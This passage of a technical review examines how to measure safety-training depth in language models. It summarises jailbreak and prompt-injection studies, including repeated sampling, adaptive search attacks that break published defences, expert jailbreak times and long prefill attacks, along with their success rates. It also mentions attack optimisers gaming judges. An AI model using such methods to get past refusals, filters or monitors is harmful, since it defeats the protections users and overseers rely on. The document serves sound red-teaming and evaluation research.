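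Biroli's results have the same problem. The main judge, a small classifier called Granite Guardian, flagged 4.4 percent of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's answers, while the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3 percent of the same answers. A hand check of 500 answers, weighted to represent the whole run, found that only 14 percent of Granite's flags were correct, compared with 79 percent of HarmBench's. On the 20 hardest prompts, only 2 of the 97 labelled answers that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. Those prompts dominate the late part of the curve under Granite, so that part reflects the judge's errors more than the model's behavior.

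The trap model's predictions also held up with the stricter judge, so this doesn't weaken the case against a fixed power law. But the barriers in the table above come from Granite's verdicts and can't be read as rates of real harm.

Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged answer themselves to catch false alarms. A smaller error remained, because their program stopped sampling a prompt once the classifier reported a success. If they later overturned that verdict, the prompt counted as unbroken even though it hadn't received its 10,000 attempts. Some curves therefore flattened at large N, which wrongly suggested a limit to the attack. A tester can avoid this by continuing to sample after a flag, then reading the flagged answers in order until one is really harmful.

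### Counting the attacker's cost in compute

Attempts differ in how much computation they use. One attack may send a ready-made prompt, while another runs the model more than a hundred times to choose the next prompt. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures computation in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Processing text takes a model about 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens) operations. The paper adds up the operations used by the target model, the judge and any model that helps the attacker, and plots attack success rate against the average total per prompt.

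Their main measure is the average compute spent per request by the time an attack has succeeded on half of the requests. They tested three attacks, with up to ten steps each, on 200 HarmBench requests: a gradient-based search for a string to add to the request, PAIR, and a random pick from eight ready-made disguises. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50 percent in trillions of operations, with the ASR after ten steps in brackets.

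| Model | Gradient search | PAIR | Ready-made disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, pretrained | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tülu 3, after demonstrations | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tülu 3, final | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
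| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

Zhang and colleagues found little change in Tülu 3's refusal of plain harmful requests between the demonstration stage and the final model. Over the same stages, the effort needed to break half of the prompts with ready-made disguises fell by half, and the attack success rate after ten steps rose from 50 to 90 percent. These results show that resistance to repeated attack can change a lot while the direct refusal score hardly moves, though the later stages weren't larger doses of safety training.

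SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional reinforcement learning for safety. After this training, PAIR and the ready-made disguises took more effort to succeed, but the gradient search took less. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the training used adversarial prompts in natural language, which are unlike the strings that a gradient search finds. Under PAIR, the ordinary model was more robust at the smallest budgets, and SafeRL was more robust at larger ones. Someone who tested only one attack at one budget could have concluded either that the extra training helped or that it did harm, depending on which attack and budget they chose.

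Compute is a poor measure for comparing models of different sizes, because each attack step takes more compute on a larger model even if that model is no better at refusing. Gradient search needed 20 times as much compute to break half of the prompts on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion version. Most of that increase comes from the difference in size. A dose-response study avoids this problem by using models of one size. With a single attack, compute then rises roughly in line with the number of attempts, so counting attempts is usually enough. Compute becomes useful when the study includes several attacks.

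### Why budgets have to match

Testing two models with different numbers of attempts can hide a large difference in how likely they are to fail on each attempt. If an attack succeeds on 1 in 1,000 attempts against model A and 1 in 100,000 against model B, a tester who makes 10 attempts per prompt on A and 1,000 on B will measure an attack success rate (ASR) of about 1 percent for both.

The same mistake affects comparisons between attacks, as *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows with eleven of them. One of these, TAP, uses a language model to search through a branching set of rewordings. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TAP had an ASR of 60.5 percent after five calls to the target, compared with 43.5 percent for Best-of-N. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0 percent to TAP's 91.5 percent. Readers can't see such a reversal when papers report only a final ASR, each with its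 own budget.

He et al. count calls to the target model, report calls to the attacker's own model separately, and object to using compute as the only scale. Outsiders don't know how much compute a closed model uses, and the provider may limit calls or suspend an account long before an attacker runs out of compute. Counting calls to the target seems right for closed models. With open weights, nobody can cut the attacker off, so compute is closer to the real constraint.

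Attack success depends on how the attempts are arranged as well as how many there are. An attacker with 100 attempts could sample one answer to each of 100 altered versions of a request, or ten answers to each of ten versions. Biroli proves that, on average, using ten versions can't do better than using 100. Answers to the same version tend to succeed or fail together, so some of the repeats add little. Every dose should therefore get the same mix of versions and repeats.

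### Budgeted tests saturate too

A strong attack can bring the success rate close to 100 percent on every model tested. An attack found by He and colleagues reached between 97.0 and 99.5 percent on all five target models within 100 calls. The models still differed in how quickly they failed, with averages ranging from 2.5 to 7.1 calls per request. In *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026), an automated search reached 100 percent on three of four open-weight models, so the final score can't rank those three. The 4 in that paper's "ASR@4" is a minimum harm score, not a number of attempts like the N in ASR@N.

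Saturation at a large attempt budget is easier to fix than saturation of a direct test, because a tester who recorded the result of every attempt can read the success rates at smaller budgets from the same data. If the models fail on the first or second attempt, though, smaller budgets won't help, and the tester needs a weaker attack.

### Summaries for a dose-response study

Whole curves are the safest way to report a dose-response study, because curves can cross and any single budget may lie at the floor or the ceiling. It doesn't take a new experiment for each N. Suppose a tester samples n answers to a prompt and finds c harmful ones. The chance that a random selection of N of those answers includes at least one harmful answer is

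1 − (n − c choose N) / (n choose N)

where "n choose N" is the number of ways to pick N answers out of n. With 5 harmful answers among 1,000, the estimate for N = 100 is 41 percent. Averaging over prompts gives ASR@N for every N up to 1,000. This works only if the tester keeps sampling after the first success.

The best single number is probably the median attempts to success, which is the N at which the attack has succeeded on half of the prompts. It is about 693 for model A and 69,300 for model B, so it keeps the hundredfold difference between them visible, unlike ASR at a fixed N. Unlike an average, it can be calculated even if the attack never succeeds on some prompts. If the attack succeeds on fewer than half of the prompts within 10,000 attempts, the tester can report the median as "more than 10,000" and add the N at which it has succeeded on 10 percent, which is about 105 for A and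 10,500 for B.

When every attempt on a prompt fails, the observation is censored. After 10,000 failed attempts, the tester knows only that the prompt needs more than 10,000, and the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper limit on p of 0.03 percent. Survival analysis has standard methods for such data, which also arise when patients are still alive at the end of a medical trial. The entries marked "not reached" in the compute table are censored in the same way, and replacing them with the largest amount of compute tested would make those models look weaker than they are.

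Leaving out the unbroken prompts is worse. When Biroli dropped prompts with fewer than three successes, the mean barrier of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 2.75 to 2.05, which raises the success rate for a prompt with the mean barrier from about 6 to 13 percent. In a dose-response study, this error would grow with the dose, because better-trained models have more unbroken prompts. The study would discard the most evidence of improvement at the largest doses, so the curve could flatten even if the training was still working.

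## What does an attack adapted to the model add?

An adaptive attack changes to suit the model, so it can find weaknesses that nobody knew about when the test began. Repeating a request many times also makes a test harder, but the attack stays the same however the model responds.

### How a fixed list reaches its own ceiling

A fixed attack is a prompt or template written before the test, usually one that worked on an earlier model. Fixed lists take little compute to run, and every model gets the same prompts. But developers can train on a public list or similar prompts, and then the ASR falls towards zero whether or not the model would resist new attacks.

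*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and three judge models checked every apparent success. Most successes came from attacks that revised their prompts over several rounds, while attacks that only obscured the text in a preset way almost never worked.

Scores on a private set of attacks can also approach the ceiling. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The next model can gain at most 8.5 points on the same set. Astra's improvement over Sol could come from general robustness or from training on similar attacks, and the score doesn't show which.

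Much of the research on adaptive attacks concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that a model reads while working for somebody else. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack on each of several defences with the best adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate was 21.7 percent for the fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for the adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 percent of the time against some of the defences that had looked strongest against fixed attacks.

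### The Attacker Moves Second

In the best-known demonstration, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported ASRs near zero. Nasr and colleagues object that those papers used either fixed prompts or general-purpose attack programs, with small budgets and without adapting the attacks to the defence.

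All four kinds of attacker repeatedly propose prompts, score the results, and use the best prompts to propose better ones.

- A gradient attacker uses the model's weights to calculate which changes of token would make the desired answer more likely. The researchers consider this method unreliable for text.
- A reinforcement learning attacker is a language model that gets a reward for successful prompts. It had five tries per session and 32 sessions per case, and training updated its weights between sessions.
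- A search attacker keeps a pool of prompts and asks a language model to rewrite the promising ones, using scores from a second model. It could query the target up to 800 times per case.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the main results for the automated attackers. For the detectors, the model behind the defence was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

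| Kind of defence | ASR after adaptation |
|---|---|
| Text added to the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 98% |
| Extra training | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PromptGuard 94%, PIGuard 71% |
| Hidden check that an attacker isn't supposed to know | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

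The published attack success rate for MetaSecAlign had been 2 percent. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1 percent of the time. The rates above 95 percent for these two defenses don't hold for every model. On GPT-5 Mini, the same search succeeded 47 percent of the time against Spotlighting and 69 percent against Prompt Sandwiching.

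Of the twelve defenses, only RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop users from getting harmful answers. RPO works by adding text to the prompt, so only Circuit Breakers counts as safety training in the sense used here. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), independent work by Schwinn and Geisler also reached a 100 percent attack success rate on both released Circuit Breakers models, after three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. Their attack alters the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, so it needs access to the weights.

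Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, and deliberately gave their attackers plenty of compute. Their results are strong evidence that the earlier near-zero attack success rates were misleading. They are less useful for deciding which defence is deeper, because many of the new rates are close to 100 percent and the benchmarks differ.

### Where the attack separates models

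Some of their other figures are closer to the data needed for a dose-response study. They ran the search attack on four models with no added defence, using 80 prompt injection cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which models carry out tasks with tools such as email.

| Model | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
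| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

MetaSecAlign is Llama-3.3 70B with extra training against prompt injection, so the first two rows compare a model before and after that training. The training prevented most of the fixed attack's successes but barely changed the search's final ASR. The query counts seem the most informative of the three measures, and they suggest that the training made the model about two and a half times as hard to break.

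The medians leave out cases in which the search never succeeded. This has little effect on MetaSecAlign's median, but the search failed against GPT-5 Mini in a quarter of cases, so GPT-5 Mini's true median is higher than 58.

With GPT-5 Mini, too, only the adaptive attack shows differences between set-ups. The fixed attack scored 0 percent on the model alone and with each of seven defences added, while the adaptive attack scored between 47 and 81 percent on the same eight set-ups. The largest differences are too big to come from the choice of 80 cases alone. But the researchers ran the adaptive attack only once per case and report that results vary a lot between runs, so small differences between the defences mean little.

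### Hours of expert work

Another way to avoid a ceiling is to measure how long a skilled person needs to break a model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, looks for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later one took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. Both attacks worked about equally well on requests about biological misuse.

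A final success rate would have shown the two systems as nearly equal, but one took about 40 times as many hours to break as the other. Hours have no upper limit, so this measure would still register an improvement if the next system took 70 hours, or 700. However, testers have limited time, and if they haven't broken a system by the end of it, they learn only that breaking it takes longer than that (a censored result).

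The difficulty of an attack can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each under $300. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. That figure is only a lower bound for each model, so it can't be used to rank the two against each other.

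AISI has broken every system it has tested, and more recent attacks haven't always taken longer. In the system card for GPT-5.6 (July 2026), OpenAI says AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours. This isn't directly comparable with the 7 hours for biology, because the subject was different and AISI could see the exact policy wording, the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' live verdicts, none of which a real attacker would have.

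Expert time is also a noisy measure, because each figure may rest on a single search by one person. Suppose a tester has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work. For two equally robust models, the probability that the second takes at least r times as long as the first is

1 / (1 + r).

The AISI gap is probably real, because a fortyfold difference would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. A threefold difference would arise by chance 25 percent of the time. A study would need about 33 independent searches per dose to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the average time at the usual 5 percent significance level. Few teams could find that many experts, let alone experts of equal skill.

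Testers also improve. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says that attackers develop more sophisticated methods each time defences get better. An hour of work in 2025 may therefore represent a stronger attack than an hour in 2024. Attack time also depends heavily on the type of harmful request. In one model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours, and one for other harmful requests took about 10 minutes.

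### Safeguards outside the model

The bigger problem for measuring safety training is that these times usually apply to a whole product, including the filters that companies put around a model to check what users write and what the model produces. AISI credits such monitoring with part of the progress it has seen.

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's own training did little to stop a universal jailbreak, but the outer layers blocked most of the attack. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for such jailbreaks and tested the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0 percent of the tasks, almost the same as its normal 83.6 percent. With the safeguards in place, the attack succeeded on 10.0 percent of the tasks, and after further fixes it succeeded on none.

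One layer can weaken while the other gets stronger. On severe biological requests, the share of safe answers from the model itself fell slightly, from 95.8 percent for GPT-5.5 to 94.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI described the complete set of safeguards as its most comprehensive so far. Anthropic's Fable 5 uses classifiers to detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8, so somebody timing attacks on Fable 5 in that area could be measuring the classifier and the older model's training.

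A dose-response study should therefore attack the model without filters and keep the system prompt the same at every dose. Experimenters who train their own models can do this easily, but outsiders testing a commercial product usually can't.

The fall from 10.0 to 0 percent also shows that an attack stops being adaptive once the developer has seen it and patched the weakness it exploits. After OpenAI did this, the attack became another static test with a score at the floor. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

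### Choosing the strength of the attack

The curve from item response theory shows why the strength of the attack matters so much. With a set to 1, and the attack's strength s in place of a prompt's difficulty, a model with refusal tendency θ has

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^(θ − s)).

Take three invented doses with θ equal to 1, 2 and 3:

| Attack | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (s = −3) | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
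| Moderate (s = 2) | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Strong (s = 7) | 99.8% | 99.3% | 98.2% |

The models are equally far apart in every row, but the difference is easy to see only with the moderate attack. With 300 requests, a tester using the weak attack would expect about five harmful answers at the low dose and one at the high dose. With the strong attack, the tester would expect about one refusal at the low dose and five at the high dose. A tester who picks the strongest attack available may therefore again find no clear difference between the models.

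One solution is to test every dose against attacks of several strengths, which could be a plain request, a fixed disguise, and searches with 10, 100 and 800 queries. Strength can also vary with what the attacker knows. Against MELON, with Llama-3.3 70B as the model, the search used by Nasr and colleagues had an attack success rate of 76 percent when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95 percent when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. If high doses do better at several neighbouring strengths, the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice of attack.

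A pilot study can narrow the range of attack strengths. The experimenter runs the attack on the models with the lowest and highest doses, using requests that won't appear in the main study, and adjusts its strength until neither model scores close to 0 or 100 percent. If no single strength does this, the main study needs at least two. The settings then have to stay the same for every dose.

### Equal effort at every dose

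In the formula above, ASR depends only on the difference between θ and s, so lowering s by 1 has the same effect as raising θ by 1. If the attacker works less thoroughly on one model, that model's safety training will look deeper, and the mistake can't be detected from the ASR.

In the human competition, 23.8 percent of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with the PromptGuard detector in place, compared with 9.3 percent without it. A detector that can only block text should not make a model easier to attack, so the people and submissions must have differed between the two conditions. Skill varied widely, some participants may have sent many poor attempts, and the prizes rewarded resubmitting shorter versions of a prompt that already worked. Blinding alone doesn't solve this problem, because participants already didn't know whether a defence was present.

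Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement learning attacker got uniformly low scores at first, then found a few prompts that partly worked and improved quickly. Stopping the study before that jump would have made the defence look strong. A high-dose model could cause the same delay, because an attacker learns little while every attempt gets a flat refusal. Experimenters should check whether success was still rising when the attack reached its query limit. In the AgentDojo tests, the search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, well before its limit of 800.

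The experimenter can also check for incomplete adaptation with little extra work by trying the successful prompts from each dose on the models at all the other doses. If prompts from other doses break a model more often than its own attacker did, the search on that model wasn't thorough enough. The best result from any source is then a better estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

When people do the testing, the order in which they attack the models can affect the results. Someone who breaks the low-dose model first will apply what they learned to the high-dose model, which makes the larger dose look less effective. Testers should get the models in random order, without knowing the doses, and have the same number of hours for each.

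An optimiser can also find attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. In an early version of the attack on StruQ, repeating a string many times raised the attacker's score without showing any real weakness. As the dose rises and real successes become rarer, these false successes will make up a larger share of those recorded, so the highest doses need the most careful checking by hand. Nasr and colleagues manually checked all their attacks for this reason.

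### Can anyone repeat the result?

A fair objection to adaptive testing is that its results are hard to reproduce, because they depend on who designed the attack and how long they kept trying, whereas a fixed list gives every laboratory the same prompts. Nasr and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 96 percent against MetaSecAlign. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reported no more than 50 percent, but with a different attacker and smaller models, so neither figure measures the defence alone.

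An adaptive test can use a fixed procedure even though the prompts differ from model to model. The experimenter publishes the attacker's code, starting prompts and scoring rule, and sets the same budget for every dose. The attacking language model should have downloadable weights, because a company can change or withdraw a closed model. A reinforcement learning attacker has to start from the same weights at every dose, or it will carry over what it learned from the previous model.

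Running several random seeds per dose then shows how much of the result is due to chance. People can look for the models' weaknesses during the pilot study, and a program can repeat the attack equally often on every model. The search attack needs this repetition. It succeeded in 69 percent of the 29 scenarios that people also attempted, while at least one person succeeded in each. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have helped the search considerably.

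Freezing the code gives up some adaptation. A program that suits one defence may miss the weak point of another, which is a serious limitation when comparing twelve different designs. It matters less in a dose-response study, where every model has had the same kind of training in different amounts. The code will also lose its value if developers train against it, but experimenters control their own training data and can keep the attacker's prompts out.

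## How far into a harmful answer does refusal survive?

Testers use repeated sampling and adaptive attacks to search for an input that gets a model to begin a harmful answer. Prefilling doesn't require this search because the tester supplies the beginning of the answer. The tester can supply longer and longer beginnings to find out how far into a harmful answer the model will still refuse.

### The prefill depth curve

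To draw a prefill depth curve, a tester pairs each harmful request x with a harmful reference answer h, supplies the first k tokens of h, and samples the rest of the answer y from

P(y | x, h₁, h₂, …, hₖ).

A judge classifies the continuation, and the tester plots the ASR or the refusal rate against k. When k is 0, the tester supplies none of the answer, so a direct refusal test gives only the first point on the curve. The other points measure how likely the model is to continue a harmful answer that has already begun. Safety training may hardly change that likelihood if it mainly teaches the model to open with a refusal.

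In 2024, Qi and colleagues published the curves that later work builds on. They tested the chat version of Llama-2-7B, taking the prefills from the same harmful HEx-PHI answers they had used to compare chat and base models. They left the system prompt blank, which generally raises the ASR. The second row of the table shows the same model after extra training on safety recovery examples, which begin with harmful text and then return to a refusal.

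| ASR by number of tokens supplied | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| After recovery training | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The original model's ASR was near zero with no tokens supplied and rose to 57 percent as more were added. The first five tokens produced about three quarters of that rise. Going from 20 to 40 tokens added less than a point, which is within the variation between runs. The model didn't necessarily refuse the other 43 percent of requests, since only answers with the top harmfulness score counted as successes.

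### How recovery training works

Each safety recovery example has three parts: a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Qi and colleagues collected 256 requests that didn't overlap with their test sets. The original Llama model wrote the refusals, and a jailbroken copy of it wrote the harmful answers. Training then minimised

−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)

with k set to 0 half of the time and otherwise drawn at random from 1 to 100. The model therefore practised refusing from many different points in a harmful answer, often in the middle of a sentence. It never practised writing the harmful part, because the formula counts only the tokens of the refusal.

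To preserve the model's other behaviour, the training data also included harmless Alpaca instructions paired with the model's own original answers, four for every safety example. Ten passes through the 256 examples took about 160 weight updates. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

The training also helped against two attacks it hadn't included, though mostly less than it helped against prefilling. GCG uses gradients to search for a string to add to the request. Its ASR fell from 36.5 to 18.4 percent on HEx-PHI and from 65.6 to 19.0 percent on AdvBench. Prefilling's ASR on HEx-PHI fell by a factor of at least 12 at every length. GCG may have remained more effective because its string stays in the prompt and can keep discouraging refusal after the opening. The second attack tries many decoding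 settings for each request and keeps the most harmful answer. Its ASR fell from 54.9 to 11.3 percent on HEx-PHI and from 84.3 to 1.0 percent on MaliciousInstruct.

Just 256 examples of recovery training brought the rate of harmful answers after a prefill close to the floor, at least in a model that already refused plain requests. Prefills of 40 tokens or fewer could therefore become too easy a test to distinguish between larger amounts of recovery training.

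### Prefills of up to 2,500 tokens

A tester can make a prefill test harder by supplying more text. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a GPT model to produce harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, and used up to the first 2,500 tokens of each as a prefill. They tested nine open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 4 on requests from AdvBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. They counted a continuation as a refusal if a phrase such as "I cannot" appeared in its first 50 tokens.

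On AdvBench, most models refused nearly every request when no tokens of the answer were supplied, but fewer than 10 percent after 25 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25 percent at 100 tokens and between 0 and 15 percent at the greatest depths.

Refusal rates also fell eventually in models with recovery training. A recovery-trained version of Gemma-2-9B still refused about 90 percent of requests at 100 tokens into a harmful answer. At 500 tokens it refused between 47 and 61 percent, depending on the prompt list, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3 percent. On average, recovery-trained models refused about 40 percent at 500 tokens.

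Qi and colleagues train on prefills of at most 100 tokens, so a 500-token prefill is far longer than any in that training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues conclude that recovery training only moves the point of failure and leads to an arms race between the depth of training and the depth of attack. Their results fit that conclusion, although a model trained on 1,000-token prefills might generalise better than one trained on 100-token prefills.

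The benefit also depends on the model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes training in which a model first commits to refusing or answering. To test it, the researchers forced the decision to refuse and then supplied the start of a harmful reply. Safety eventually fell in every case, but the decline was gradual for the trained Llama model. The trained Qwen3 model did only slightly better than the untrained one and lost that advantage at greater depths.

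Failures at 500 tokens matter less for misuse than failures at 25, because somebody who can supply 500 tokens of a harmful answer has already written much of it. Failures at 100 to 200 tokens are more worrying, because Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that generic text of that length, with little harmful detail, could be enough to get a long harmful answer from Claude Sonnet 4. Long prefills are useful in a dose-response study mainly because they can show differences between well-trained models.

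### Recognising harm without refusing

Models that no longer refuse may still have an internal signal that an answer is harmful. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues looked for one with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They interrupted each answer, inserted the markers that normally open the model's turn, and applied the probe at one of them. The probe detected nearly 100 percent of the harmful answers in all nine open-weight models, even after 2,500 tokens.

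Models can sometimes act on this signal. When the researchers inserted the same markers and let the models write a little more, many started refusing again. An approximation of this method raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to at least 90 percent at every depth.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) similarly found that a prefill reduced refusal from 100 to 0 percent on prompts that the model internally represented as harmful, without changing that representation. According to the paper, the shallow part is the step that turns recognition of harm into a refusal. "Shallow" therefore fairly describes how these models behave, but it doesn't mean that they stop representing the content as harmful while they write.

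However, the probe could have learned to recognise one model's style, because its harmful training answers came from the same jailbroken GPT model that wrote the test prefills, while the harmless ones came from other sources. Style probably doesn't fully explain the results, since the probe also worked on harmful answers that the tested models wrote themselves under attack. Checking Gemma-2-9B's output with the probe every 25 tokens reduced the average attack success rate of four jailbreaks on AdvBench from 76.5 to 2.0 percent.

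The probe's signal may not come from safety training. A model can learn from pretraining what dangerous instructions look like, and the probe did as well on a DeepSeek model that refused relatively rarely. Running the same probe on the models' pretrained versions would show how much safety training adds. A probe that scores nearly 100 percent on every model also has a ceiling effect, so its accuracy can't replace the refusal curve as a measure of dose.

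### Reducing a curve to one number

The half-depth is the number of supplied tokens at which the refusal rate falls to half its starting value. It is easy to calculate from the results of Qi and colleagues if we use 100 minus the ASR in place of the refusal rate and assume that both models start at 100 percent:

| Tokens supplied | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 | 57.9 | 48.5 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
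| After recovery training | 100 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

The original model crosses 50 percent between 5 and 10 tokens. Drawing a straight line between those points gives

5 + 5 × (57.9 − 50) / (57.9 − 48.5) ≈ 9.2 tokens.

The recovery-trained model never gets near 50 percent, so its half-depth is censored at "more than 40".

The area under the curve uses every point. Between two neighbouring depths, the area is the average of the two rates times the distance between them. For the original model this gives

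(78.95 × 5) + (53.2 × 5) + (46.2 × 10) + (43.45 × 20) ≈ 1,992.

Dividing by 40 gives an average of 49.8 percent over the first 40 tokens. The same calculation gives 96.7 percent for the recovery-trained model.

Half-depth is easier to understand, but it can be unstable when a curve flattens near the halfway mark. If the original model had levelled off at 51 percent instead of 43, its half-depth would have jumped from about 9 tokens to more than 40, while its average would have risen by only about five points. The area, in turn, depends on the longest prefill. If the test extends to 500 tokens, the first 40 make up only 8 percent of the range, and a large early difference almost disappears. Plotting k on a logarithmic scale gives the early tokens more weight. Whatever the scale, the tester should fix the range before comparing doses.

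Attack success rate (ASR) can also fall as the supplied opening gets longer. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested AdvBench requests with short affirmative openings supplied. Under its keyword judge, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 0.8 percent with two tokens, 38.3 percent with four, 29.8 percent with six and 29.6 percent with eight. Adding tokens changes the opening's content as well as its length, so the ASR at any one length should always be reported with the full curve.

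### The wording of the supplied text

The wording of a prefill can matter more than its length. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) compared 23 kinds of prefill, with five variants of each, on the 179 ClearHarm requests. Across six recent models, the average attack success rate was 19.6 percent for a general promise to help, 47.1 percent for a promise that mentioned the topic of the request, and 73.7 percent for the most effective kind of prefill.

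A prefill adapted to the model can succeed more often than a general-purpose one. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best general-purpose prefill succeeded on about 32 percent of requests, and one that imitated how the model reasons about safety succeeded on 54.8 percent. A curve based on fixed text is therefore only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve at the same depth.

The number of attempts also affects the results. Trying all 23 kinds of prefill in all five variants gives an attacker 115 chances per request, so Struppek and colleagues also made each plain request 115 times without a prefill. Even then, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83 percent of requests, which means that not all of its failures were due to prefilling. With the prefills, nearly every model came close to 100 percent. The researchers also found that larger models were generally no more robust, but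 they based this on the same 115-attempt measure, where most scores were too close to 100 percent to show much difference.

In a dose-response study, the model at each dose should get the same supplied text and the same number of samples at each depth. Drawing the curve twice, with text from two sources, would also help. One source could be a version of the same base model trained only to be helpful, since its harmful answers would resemble what the tested models might write.

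### What the judge should score

If the judge reads the prefill as part of the answer, it may rate the answer harmful even when the model refuses immediately. The ASR will then tend to rise with k regardless of how the model responds. Struppek and colleagues avoided this by showing their judges only the request and the continuation. The effect can't explain much of Qi and colleagues' curve for the original Llama model, because the recovery-trained model received the same prefills and its ASR stayed below 5 percent.

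Without the prefill, the judge may not understand a continuation that starts in the middle of a list. A tester can instead show the judge both parts but tell it to score only the continuation. To check that this works, the tester can attach an ordinary refusal to each prefill and see whether the judge still reports harm.

Keyword matching causes larger errors. Xue and colleagues judged the same six-token prefill outputs with a list of refusal phrases and with a model trained for the task:

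| Model | ASR, keywords | ASR, trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 29.8% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.1% | 22.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 92.1% | 92.5% |

Llama-3.1 often completed the supplied sentence by repeating the request and then stopped, which the keyword method counted as a successful attack. Llama-3.1 looks much weaker than Llama-2 when scored by keywords, but slightly stronger when scored by the trained judge.

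The curves in *Any-Depth Alignment* should be read with caution because they rely on keywords in the next 50 tokens. A model that finishes a harmless sentence and stops would count as failing to refuse, and so would a model that refuses after 60 tokens. A low refusal rate on these curves therefore doesn't translate directly into a rate of harmful answers. But the collapse in refusal is too large and too widespread to dismiss, and the paper also gives examples of long harmful continuations.

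### Training on the format of the test

Recovery examples and prefill tests both present a harmful request and part of a harmful answer, followed by a choice between refusing and continuing. A flat curve after recovery training might therefore reflect general robustness or just practice with this format. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of extra refusal training on the same data, one with only ordinary refusals and one with some refusals placed after 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

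| Model | Direct ASR before | Direct ASR, ordinary training | Prefill ASR before | Prefill ASR, ordinary training | Prefill ASR, harmful starts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.4% | 0.2% | 86.8% | 82.7% | 3.0% |
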